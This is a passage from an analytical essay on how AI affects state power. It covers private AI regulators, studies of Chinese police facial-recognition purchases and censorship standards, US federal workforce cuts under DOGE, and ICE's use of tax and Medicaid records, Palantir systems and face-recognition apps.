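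Someone also has to enforce the agreements. Krier thinks escrow accounts and reputations would be enough to enforce most small ones, but residents would still need a court if a trucking company refused to pay. He takes from Acemoglu the problem that no court can reliably enforce a deal against the state itself, so people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later. Krier hopes public prices and automated audits would at least make abuse more visible.

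Krier keeps the state as a "framework guarantor". It would define property and constitutional rights, enforce contracts and punish crime. It would also ban actions that nobody should be able to buy permission for, such as releasing a pathogen. For some questions, including a neighbourhood's character, AI agents would cast equal votes instead of bidding. Krier believes this would make the state much leaner. Yet his plan also calls for agent vouchers and a tax on claimed prices, and somebody would have to keep a reliable record of which truck used which street. His government might write fewer rules than today's, but it would need more state capacity than most governments have.

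Using AI agents as private substitutes for regulators is so far mainly a research programme. Economists argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could dramatically lower transaction costs in digital markets, but that much depends on whether the agents can work across platforms. Obadia (2026) sets out plans at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency for agents that negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf. The agency is publicly funded, so the state may end up helping to build private alternatives to its own regulators.

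### Private regulators with a government licence

A government can also hire out regulation and keep control of it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" for AI:

1. The government decides what result it wants, for example a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that result.
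3. Every AI company has to buy regulation from one of them.
4. The private regulators write the detailed rules, inspect the companies and compete for customers.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Private regulators could pay enough to hire experts and could update their rules without years of notice and comment. The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient one. Suppose a strict regulator charges $2 million a year and requires $10 million of safety work, while a lax one charges $1 million and requires $2 million of work. Choosing the lax regulator saves $9 million, so most companies will do so unless they expect the government to catch it.

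How easily the government can detect a lax private regulator depends on the harm. Robotaxis have enough minor crashes to expose one within months. But catastrophes are rare, so a lax regulator could go unnoticed for years. Suppose the government tolerates one catastrophe per thousand years of a company's operation, and a regulator lets each of its ten customers run ten times that risk. After five years, there is still about a 60% chance that none of them has had a catastrophe. For the most dangerous AI, the government would therefore have to examine the private regulators' methods itself, which would require some of the expertise it had hoped to outsource.

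Hammond's colleague Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, favours a similar arrangement. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he compared it to bank supervision. Bank supervisors examine how a bank runs its business and send it lists of "matters requiring attention", rather than approving every new product. Ball thinks this would suit AI companies, whose products change constantly, and that private bodies could do the work if the government chartered and audited them. He distrusts a central AI regulator because he thinks it should focus on catastrophic risk but expects interest groups to use it to protect their jobs.

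In Ball's own written proposal, companies would join voluntarily and get some protection from lawsuits in return. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, offered the same bargain. The state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court if a model injured someone. Critics could reasonably object that the victim might then lose a case because a certifier paid by the developer had made a mistake. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that year.

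Illinois adopted a compulsory version with a smaller private role when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, starting in 2028. The auditors check whether a company meets its obligations, whereas Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would also write the detailed rules. Companies therefore have less room to shop for weak rules under the Illinois law, though they could still shop for a lenient auditor.

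### Which substitutes weaken the state

Licensing can extend state capacity even when the government employs fewer people. A city with 6,000 restaurants might keep only 10 of its 20 inspectors, who can each make 600 visits a year, and require every restaurant to pay a licensed private inspector for four visits a year. The private inspectors would make 24,000 visits, twice as many as the full public team made, and the city's ten could recheck a quarter of them. The city would know more about its kitchens than before. If it dismissed the last ten, the private visits would continue and the statistics might look just as good, but nobody could tell whether the inspectors were passing dirty kitchens to keep their customers.

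By this standard, New York extended its capacity when it made Uber and Lyft report their trips and kept staff who could use the data. California can still take a robotaxi fleet off the road. The Illinois audits could also strengthen the state, if officials there can tell a good audit from a bad one.

In Hammond's scenario, consumers come to trust AI underwriters over government inspectors, which is a more worrying case. An insurer has a reason to prevent accidents it would have to pay for. But a worker breathing dust in a factory is not the insurer's customer, and the insurer loses money only if a court can make the factory pay. If underwriters replaced inspectors and the government kept no power to check the underwriters, the state would lose capacity even if most food stayed safe.

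Private services, such as the neighbourhood surveillance that Hammond predicts, can gradually weaken public ones through politics. People who already pay for private security have less reason to vote for taxes to fund the police. People who can't afford private security would then depend on a worse police service, and fewer influential people would complain about it.

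## AI surveillance and state power in China

In China, private technology companies mostly supply the police instead of competing with them. Between 2013 and 2019, more than a thousand facial-recognition firms won at least one contract from the police or another public security agency. The Ministry of Finance keeps a database of such contracts, which makes Chinese policing the best-measured case for the forecast that AI strengthens states.

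In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the records to test whether facial recognition helps an authoritarian government control unrest, and whether police contracts help companies develop more AI. If both are true, AI and authoritarian rule can keep strengthening each other.

### Police purchases after unrest

The economists searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. They measured unrest with GDELT, a project that extracts events from news reports worldwide. It recorded 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

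They then followed China's prefectures, which usually consist of a city and the surrounding area. When a prefecture had about 18 more incidents than usual in a quarter (one standard deviation), its public security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more facial-recognition contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7.

A third factor could cause both unrest and police purchases of facial recognition, though. A fast-growing city, for example, might have more land disputes and more money for police technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When people are protesting in several parts of China, a thunderstorm might keep people at home in one city while others gather elsewhere. The storm has no obvious effect on whether police buy facial recognition three months later, except through its effect on unrest.

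A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Weather alone was a weak predictor, but it became useful when combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect rose to about 1.3 extra contracts when it was based only on the unrest that the weather predicted.

Storms can also damage a local economy, but controlling for local income and government revenue did not change the result. The estimate applies best to protests that bad weather can prevent, and the police may respond differently to a movement that protests even in bad weather.

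The police also seem to have changed how they worked. They bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. They would have had less reason to reorganise their staff if they had bought AI only to impress their superiors.

### The effect on protest

Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually brings protesters onto the streets has less effect where the police already own more AI. They used weather because police buy AI where they expect trouble, which makes a direct comparison of cities with more and less AI misleading. One standard deviation more AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, so weather that led to four extra incidents in an average city would lead to about three in a city with that much more AI. The reduction was more than half where police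 had bought both AI and cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect.

This result is less certain than the one about purchases. The 95% confidence interval for the main estimate runs from roughly zero to a reduction of about half. Although the weather is random, AI is not randomly distributed across cities, so cities with more of it may also have more informers or better-organised police. However, the economists found that AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, and that neither past unrest nor local leaders' career incentives explained the pattern.

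The data include only reported unrest, so if police with better surveillance also keep reporters away, reports could fall faster than protests do. The economists think this is unlikely to explain the result, because Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and because they found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. They do not believe AI is the main reason for China's stability.

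### The effect on AI companies

When firms won their first public security contract after unrest, they released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that police contracts gave the firms large amounts of video to train their software.

Winning any government contract may explain some of this increase. The police suppliers still released nearly ten more products than firms that won contracts from other agencies in places with similar unrest. But the gap shrinks to about four after controlling for firm size and contract value, and this smaller gap is statistically significant with only some measures of unrest.

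A product count also gives a modest new program for counting pedestrians the same weight as a breakthrough. The economists found no sign that the contracts harmed other facial-recognition firms, but could not tell whether the contracts drew engineers away from other kinds of AI.

### Exports of surveillance AI

The police suppliers were also more likely to start selling abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), the same economists used company announcements and news reports to find 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. Chinese firms made 250 of them and American firms 215.

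China's surveillance AI went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, by about 22 percentage points compared with its exports of other advanced technology. American exports showed no such bias. An autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest rose by one standard deviation. Purchases of American AI did not rise in the same way.

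Beraja and colleagues found that the quality of elections fell more in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They do not claim that the AI caused the decline, since a government that is cracking down may both buy cameras and harass the opposition. They found a similar though less certain decline among buyers of American AI, which suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than which country the seller is from.

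Only 1 of the 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter buyers. These numbers are small. If the six transitions had occurred at random among the 44 countries, the heavier buyers would have had one or none about 11% of the time.

### What Chinese agencies use and what vendors advertise

Both studies use data from before the spread of large language models. Since then the Chinese government has tried to spread AI throughout the economy and government. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 calls for more than 70% of key economic and governance areas to use the newest AI devices and agents by 2027.

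Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) studied Chinese procurement documents, police announcements and job advertisements for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute report *The party's AI*. They warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do.

Some systems exist mainly as plans. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes patents and proposals for AI that would use camera footage, social media posts and reports from social services to help police predict incidents. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that manufacturers at a police equipment exhibition in Beijing advertised cameras that supposedly measure a suspect's vital signs and "core motivation".

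| Use of AI | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing protesters | Police visited people at home after the 2022 protests, including some who had covered their faces | In use |
| Censoring online posts | Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell the tools, but companies still hire human censors | In use, with human help |
| Language models in police systems | Local governments and police announced them in 2025 | Announced, effect unknown |
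| Recommending sentences | A Shanghai system for prosecutors can do it | In use, influence on judges unknown |
| Predicting unrest | Patents and proposals | Mostly planned |
| Reading motives from video | Manufacturers' claims | Advertised |

The evidence is strongest for censorship, because outsiders can test the models. Ryan and colleagues showed politically sensitive images to several Chinese models, which refused to describe them or left out sensitive details more often than American models did. The Chinese models sometimes refused even when they ran on American servers, so at least part of the censorship is in the models themselves.

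A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical censorship requirements for AI developers. They must exclude any training data source that is more than 5% "illegal or undesirable". A model must refuse at least 95% of test questions on forbidden subjects but fewer than 5% of those it is allowed to answer. A companion set of test questions classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

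These limits allow many mistakes. If a chatbot received 100 million questions a day and 1% were forbidden, it could answer 50,000 forbidden questions and refuse almost five million harmless ones while meeting both limits.

Police systems are harder to judge from outside. The "City Brain" in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, had at least 290,000 connected cameras by 2021. In 2023 one of the district's towns ordered software to detect illegal parking and raise an alarm when crowds gather, and Baidu won the contract to build it. The order shows what officials wanted, but not how often the alarm goes off or whether anyone responds.

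In 2020 a Ministry of Public Security newspaper reported that Hangzhou's police system had recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers had made the arrest within 17 minutes. The city has since added a DeepSeek language model to its City Brain, but Ryan and colleagues judge that such uses of generative AI are still at a fairly early stage.

In 2022 the Supreme People's Court ordered every court to develop an AI system by 2025, but said that AI would only assist judges. China has a shortage of well-trained lawyers and judges, so AI could help courts clear backlogs and make sentences more consistent. But defence lawyers cannot examine the Shanghai model that recommends sentences, so trials may become less fair even if sentencing becomes more consistent.

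The official account is much more confident. In *AI-empowered safety*, an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Ji (2026) calls AI a main driver of growing public safety and cites a 12.8% fall in criminal cases in 2025. One year's figures cannot establish this, since crime can fall for many reasons and police may record fewer cases.

### Fragmented data and nervous officials

China has been trying to connect its police records since well before the latest AI. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) describes a national project to link surveillance equipment with personal information in public records. In 2017 the government began promoting "smart policing", partly to get provincial police agencies to combine their data. *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters* (netaskari) calls these agencies "notoriously fragmented".

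Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, find that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security, but the agencies that do the work remain fragmented. They describe AI as a workaround for this fragmentation and warn that it may create new vulnerabilities. Even accurate facial recognition in one province can fail to help police make an arrest if the warrant is in another province's database.

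Most commercial Chinese models cannot monitor Uyghur or Tibetan well, so the government is paying for models that can. A law in force since July 2026 forbids parents to teach children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce a law this broad, but they criticise the common assumption that a system able to do so already exists.

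Even with better data, the state would still have to decide how suspicious someone must look before the police act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are organising a protest. A sensitive system might flag 900 of them but make enemies by also flagging 100,000 innocent people. One with a higher threshold might flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss 600 of the organisers, leaving them free.

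Better models could reduce both kinds of error, but people also adapt. In November 2022, crowds protesting against pandemic lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, though it helped police find protesters afterwards. On 7 December, the government announced that it would broadly relax the rules, under economic strain as well as public pressure.

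Local officials make the data worse because Beijing judges them partly on whether they prevent protests and petitions, which gives them a reason to hide trouble. If a mayor reports only three of ten protests, a model trained on those reports may treat the other seven grievances as harmless. Successful repression can also deprive the government of information, because protests and news reports about them can show Beijing where local officials are failing. For example, if a city's residents are too frightened to complain about a polluted river, the city may look well governed until people fall ill.

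AI may also help the party's opponents. Cowhig (2026) reports in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* that China's Ministry of State Security worries that cheap, persuasive AI-written messages could threaten the party's rule.

### The same technology with courts and elections

Acemoglu and Robinson used China as their example of a despotic Leviathan before any of these studies appeared. The Communist Party already controlled the courts and faced no competitive elections, so the evidence shows what AI does in a society outside the corridor. In Mann's terms, facial recognition somewhat increased the infrastructural power of a government that already had great despotic power.

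The same purchases would be less likely to suppress protest in a country with independent courts and elections. Elected politicians would have to pay for the system even though some of the protesters and their relatives vote. Judges would have to let the police identify peaceful demonstrators and keep the records. Protesters would also have to fear being identified. A Chinese protester who gets a warning visit from the police has little recourse, but in a country with independent courts the same visit could lead to a lawsuit and embarrassing news coverage. AI companies would benefit as they did in China only if privacy law let them use police data to develop commercial products.

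The export study gives some evidence that institutions make a difference. Mature democracies signed about 18 surveillance AI deals each, compared with 8.5 for other countries, partly because they are richer. But they did not buy more from China in years of unrest, and their elections showed no consistent decline when they bought Chinese systems during unrest.

These data end in 2021, so they cannot show how democracies will use much cheaper and more capable AI. They also do not show that a democracy is safe if its courts are already losing their independence. Even with good courts, surveillance could discourage protest without the police breaking any law. For example, a foreign student may stay home from a march for fear of losing a visa, even if citizens still attend because they expect a judge to throw out an unfair charge.

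## Fewer officials and wider data use in the United States since 2025

The United States has independent courts and competitive elections, and since January 2025 its government has moved toward both outcomes forecast for AI, a hollowed-out administrative state and a stronger one. Most federal agencies have lost more than a tenth of their staff. Meanwhile, immigration authorities have gained money, recruits, face recognition and records that other agencies collected for other purposes. AI's role in either change is less clear.

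### Which agencies shrank

The fullest official count, in GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), covers the civilian staff of 22 major agencies.

| Agency | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 4,273 | 2,326 | −45.6% |
| Housing and Urban Development | 8,090 | 5,625 | −30.5% |
| Treasury, including the IRS | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26.1% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 16,990 | 12,956 | −23.7% |
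| Labor | 14,504 | 11,155 | −23.1% |
| Veterans Affairs | 480,075 | 445,256 | −7.3% |
| Homeland Security | 231,337 | 229,342 | −0.9% |
| All 22 agencies | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11.3% |

The Defense Department lost the most employees, about 83,000. The US Agency for International Development, which sent GAO no figures, shrank from 4,895 employees to 258. Homeland Security stayed almost the same size because it hired 25,728 people while 27,934 left.

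In *Workforce Changes*, the Office of Personnel Management counted 258,108 fewer federal employees in September 2026 than at President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, though some Defense Department figures were missing. Nearly all of the decline happened in the first year.

Of the 378,000 people who left the 22 agencies, only 2% were formally laid off, while 83% retired or resigned, including about 129,000 who accepted "deferred resignation", which let them stay at home on full pay for some months before leaving. An offer like this lets employees choose which jobs disappear, and the people who can most easily find other work have the most reason to accept. Agencies have since replaced 20,600 of the people who accepted (Newhouse, 2026, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*). OPM responded that agencies did not replace about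 85% of those who left.

### Food inspectors and claims examiners

The totals don't show what has happened to particular jobs. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) reports that the government hired one food inspector in the first eight months of 2026, when it would usually hire nearly 300. Veterans Affairs hired six disability claims examiners, when it would usually hire about 1,000, and about 2,600 had left since January 2025. Federal lawyers were quitting at nearly twice their highest rate before 2025.

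Hiring freezes hollow out an agency slowly. If a food inspection agency with 1,000 staff loses 8% of them each year and doesn't replace them, it has about 780 left after three years. It will then carry out roughly a fifth fewer inspections, even if the government repeals no food laws and dismisses no inspectors.

So far the effects on output are uneven. The IRS is auditing fewer people, but Veterans Affairs announced that it had decided a record number of disability claims in fiscal 2025, more than three million. Overtime and better software can keep output up for a while after hiring stops, so veterans' waiting times in 2027 and 2028 will be the fairest test of the department. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the cuts, argues in *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* that the administration published so little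 during 2025 that nobody could assess the effect on services.

Federal workforce data improved in January 2026, when OPM launched a website with monthly figures. Haddad goes through each release with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a small example of AI helping society monitor the state. Around the start of December, OPM took two of its public dashboards offline. According to *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* (Heckman, 2026), the agency called this a precaution while it reviewed how much of the underlying data people could access.

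### The Department of Government Efficiency

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office. It placed small teams inside agencies to find savings, and in February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to prepare for layoffs as part of DOGE's "workforce optimization initiative". Elon Musk left the government that May. By November, the director of the Office of Personnel Management was saying that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body.

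Apart from the tools for repealing rules, DOGE's best-documented use of AI was at Veterans Affairs. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used a language model to decide which of the department's contracts were "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. The tool marked over 2,000 contracts as munchable. It processed only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It also invented contract values, listing more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer told ProPublica that nobody should simply run the code and follow its advice.

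The tool was bad, but it did not cancel anything by itself, and officials could check the list it produced. It also had little to do with the loss of 256,000 staff. The hiring freeze and the deferred resignation offer required only a few memos and a mass email.

The financial result is modest too. Rowland (2026) reports that the federal workforce shrank by 256,000 in 2025 but the deficit barely moved. If each departed employee had cost $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, the government would eventually save about $38 billion a year, roughly half a percent of its spending of about $7 trillion.

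### The federal inventory of AI uses

Federal agencies have to publish an annual list of how they use AI. The latest, covering 2025, contains 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports an increase of 105% from a 2024 total of 1,757. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* and Brookings report an increase of about 70%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100.

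Part of the growth in reported AI uses comes only from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, and the agency told FedScoop that this was mostly because it had started counting research projects it used to leave out. The rest of the government still added about 1,000 uses.

Science is the most common category of AI use in the US federal government, followed by administration, information technology, law enforcement and health. Only 1,818 of the uses had reached a pilot or full operation, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

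About 12% of the listed uses, or some 430, are classed as "high-impact". That category replaced the Biden administration's labels for AI that affects people's rights or safety, which had covered roughly 16%. Agencies must either follow minimum rules for managing the risks of these uses or stop them. Another 110 uses looked high-impact at first, but agencies decided they were not.

Many agencies justified this by saying that AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this definition was extremely narrow. An officer who detains someone after a face scan and a quick database check could say that neither was the principal basis, even if the scan prompted the check.

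The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies and, as Brookings notes, DOGE's use of AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies report ordinary commercial products in bulk. Yet these may be the most widely used AI tools, since more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The inventory is therefore a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a chatbot given to 10,000 people counts as at most one entry, the same as a single laboratory experiment.

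### Tax and health records for immigration enforcement

In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos" and share unclassified records to find waste and fraud. That June the Supreme Court let DOGE see Social Security records while a lawsuit over that access continued. The two largest transfers for deportation, of tax records and health records, both went wrong.

US law has restricted the sharing of tax records since the Watergate scandal. Under an agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the IRS began in July 2025 to process requests for the addresses of as many as 1.28 million people whom ICE suspected of living in the country unlawfully. The law requires ICE to first supply an address for each taxpayer. Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that the IRS instead accepted any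 request with a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if the number was not a real ZIP code (for example, "00000").

The IRS had given ICE 47,289 taxpayer records by the time a judge blocked the data-sharing policy in November 2025. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* that a three-judge appeals panel unanimously upheld the block on 8 September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". She called the administration's argument that the block hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

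The health records come from Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. More than 20 states had sued to stop ICE from getting them. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed ICE to receive some details, such as home addresses, but in the states that had sued only for immigrants without lawful status. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* describes what happened next:

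1. In January 2026 Medicaid officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.
2. In late May, after officials admitted this, the judge paused the sharing.
3. Officials then sent the large file again by mistake, while they were trying to share data from other states.
4. ICE deleted it, searched more widely a day later, and found that half a dozen users still had the January copy.
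5. In July the states revealed that ICE had also passed the file to Palantir, a data-analysis company, in a Microsoft Teams chat.

Palantir says it has purged the file, but an ICE official told the court it was technically difficult to promise that every version had been found. Meanwhile, the Justice Department asked Judge Chhabria to let ICE have records on more kinds of immigrants. He later ordered 22 states and the administration to agree on the scope of his injunction, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*.

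Sitaraman points out that a government loses expertise quickly and rebuilds it slowly. Data, by contrast, is quick to acquire and slow to remove, since an agency can copy millions of records in minutes and a court may need months to establish who still has them.

### ImmigrationOS and Palantir's other contracts

Palantir's software combines much of this information. In April 2025 ICE gave the company $30 million to build ImmigrationOS. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the system's purposes are to find and arrest the people ICE most wants to deport, to track in nearly real time who leaves voluntarily, and to organise deportations more efficiently.

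ICE held no competition for the contract. Its procurement notice, *Investigative Case Management* (2025), cites "urgency" as the legal authority. ICE argued that only Palantir could do the work without unacceptable delays, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Spending has grown since then.

| Date | Work for ICE | Value |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | ImmigrationOS, added to an existing contract | $30 million |
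| September 2025 | Renewal of that work | about $60 million in total |
| By April 2026 | Everything on the existing contract | $150.7 million |
| April 2026 | New order for the deportation branch's case system | $86.3 million |
| June 2026 | Modernising the investigators' case system | about $45.8 million |
| October 2026 | Moving visa-screening records to Palantir | no price given |

The third and fourth figures come from Voidly's copies of federal spending records, and the last two come from Tang's *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (2026).

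ICE has a defensible reason to rely on Palantir. Its investigators had spent more than $150 million on their own analysis platform, and an inspector general found that agents in six of the eleven field offices examined had largely stopped using it. But Tang notes that each system ICE moves to Palantir makes leaving harder. Forethought advises buying critical AI from several independent companies instead.

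Moving records can also move the errors in them. In 2022 an audit of 120 visa files found 13 without enough support for the analysts' conclusions, partly because data transfers had failed. ICE had not completed any of the auditors' three recommendations by October 2026, and it did not explain how it would check the files after the move.

Deportation officers have a Palantir app called ELITE on their phones. It shows possible targets on a map, with a dossier on each and a "confidence score" for the person's current address, according to 404 Media. If officers visited 1,000 homes with a score of 80%, and the scores were accurate, about 200 would be the wrong address.

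Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ICE never published the privacy assessment the law requires for ELITE, and that officers could open the app before they had passed a background check. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* that ICE also buys commercial data for a Palantir system, so it does not depend only on government records. ICE could therefore still find people's addresses if a court blocked its access to tax records.

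### Face recognition and people who watch arrests

Immigration agents also use a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify. WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* reports an estimate that ICE had used the app more than 100,000 times, on citizens as well as immigrants. WIRED found that the app was not designed to identify people reliably on the street, and that the Department of Homeland Security approved it only after dropping its own privacy rules.

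The Department of Homeland Security's face-scanning app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). A larger database makes false matches more likely. If the software confused two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search through all 1.2 billion images would produce about 1,200 false matches, and officers would need other information to choose among them.

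During one raid, ICE's facial recognition app gave two different wrong names for the same detained woman, according to an official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE has nevertheless called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. Illinois has sued, objecting, among other things, that the Department of Homeland Security keeps the scans for 15 years, even those of citizens, according to Biometric Update. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that in June 2026 ICE was planning to offer a face-scanning app to other police agencies, possibly more than a thousand.

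Immigration authorities also monitor social media. In October 2025 ICE published plans to hire nearly 30 contractors to search it around the clock for leads, which suggests that AI could not yet do this work alone. Agents in Minnesota used Clearview AI, a face-search tool that collects pictures from the internet, to gather photos of one protester going back more than a decade, according to FOX 9's *Federal agents used facial recognition tech to compile protestor photos*.

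The department denies keeping a database of protesters. But *ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, told Congress in a letter that the agency keeps official records on some people it never arrested. He wrote that ICE collects information when it reasonably believes someone is involved in a possible crime, or when dealing with threats to officers. Civil liberties lawyers object that officials have treated filming an arrest as such a threat.

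In January 2026 Xenia Pantos stopped for a few minutes in Portland, Maine, to watch masked agents. Hours later a man who said he was from Homeland Security phoned Pantos's spouse, who owned the car Pantos had used. He warned that people who watched agents were going onto a domestic terrorist watch list. When the couple crossed the border from Canada in March, an officer asked about that car, although they were in a different one. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records that show how ICE's information can reach border officers. In a related hearing, however, the government's lawyer said a search had found no records on two other observers, according to Mother Jones (2026).

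Pantos was too frightened to watch ICE again, but joined other observers in suing the government and talked to reporters about it.

### Resignations, leaks and court orders

Rozenshtein's worry about obedient AI officials rests on the premise that human officials slow presidents down. Since 2025, they have done this more by leaving and talking than by refusing orders. The Treasury's most senior career official, David Lebryk, left in January 2025 after a dispute over DOGE's access to the payment system. The acting head of the IRS, Melanie Krause, resigned in April after the Treasury signed the agreement with ICE. Both projects went ahead without them. When tens of thousands of experienced employees take a payment to leave, an administration also loses many of those most likely to object to its next order.

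Leaks were more useful. For example, five ICE officials told Loftus about the access to ELITE. Haddad reports that three in ten of ICE's new officers have already left, though her figures do not show why.

Courts and Congress had more power to stop things, with mixed results.

| Project | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing new employees, early 2025 | Two courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate them | Higher courts suspended both orders |
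| Large layoffs, 2025 | A court paused them at about 20 agencies | The Supreme Court lifted the pause |
| Layoffs of October 2025 | A court paused them, then Congress cancelled them | Congress barred new ones until 30 January 2026 |
| Tax addresses for ICE | A court blocked the sharing | Upheld on appeal, after 47,289 disclosures |
| Medicaid records for ICE | A court limited, then paused, the sharing | Officials broke the limits more than once |

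The Supreme Court has also increased the president's power over senior officials. In May 2025 it let Trump keep members of two independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, and in September it did the same with a member of the Federal Trade Commission. One of the boards hears appeals from dismissed civil servants. These rulings leave ordinary clerks' legal protection in place, but a clerk who refuses an unlawful order is safer when the people who would hear an appeal against dismissal are secure in their own jobs.

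The tax case comes closest to the danger Rozenshtein describes, and it happened without AI. A form that checked for five digits replaced an official who might have asked why a request had no address. Better software could just as easily have rejected every request without an address, and a modern language model could have checked whether each address was plausible. Automation removed a safeguard in this case because the IRS chose a rule that did not comply with the law.

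AI has started to help the president control agencies more directly. One agency in the Department of Health and Human Services uses it to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office, has suggested using AI on policy documents to keep agencies "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent". These uses are still far from the presidential oracle Rozenshtein imagines, because the tools search for conflicts with orders a president has already issued.

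### The dispute over efficiency and lawful enforcement

Supporters of the cuts see a democratic mandate. The Washington Times (2026) reports that when the federal workforce reached its smallest size since 1966, Senator Mike Lee wrote, "I voted for this. Did you?" Ueland argues that AI frees employees for questions that need a human. On immigration, the administration says that it is enforcing laws Congress passed and that its methods are constitutional. Congress funded much of this enforcement, raising ICE's annual budget from about $8 billion to roughly $28 billion in July 2025, according to *ICE and Palantir*, a page by the law firm Lieff Cabraser.

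The mandate for the cuts is weaker where Congress had not agreed to them. Trump's own budget for 2026 proposed about 140,000 fewer employees, or 6%, but the administration had cut nearly 10% by November 2025, mostly before Congress had finished the spending bills. CBPP objects that the administration bypassed Congress. In *The number of federal employees is down* (2026), the political scientist Don Kettl objects instead that the workforce at the start of Trump's second term was no larger than under Ronald Reagan, although the population had grown a great deal, and that the cuts have caused a "hemorrhage of experts".

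Both sides can be right about different agencies. The failure of ICE's own analysis platform suggests that the government wastes money on work a company could do better. But there is no comparable substitute for a food inspectorate that hires one person in eight months.

### Which powers changed, and how much AI contributed

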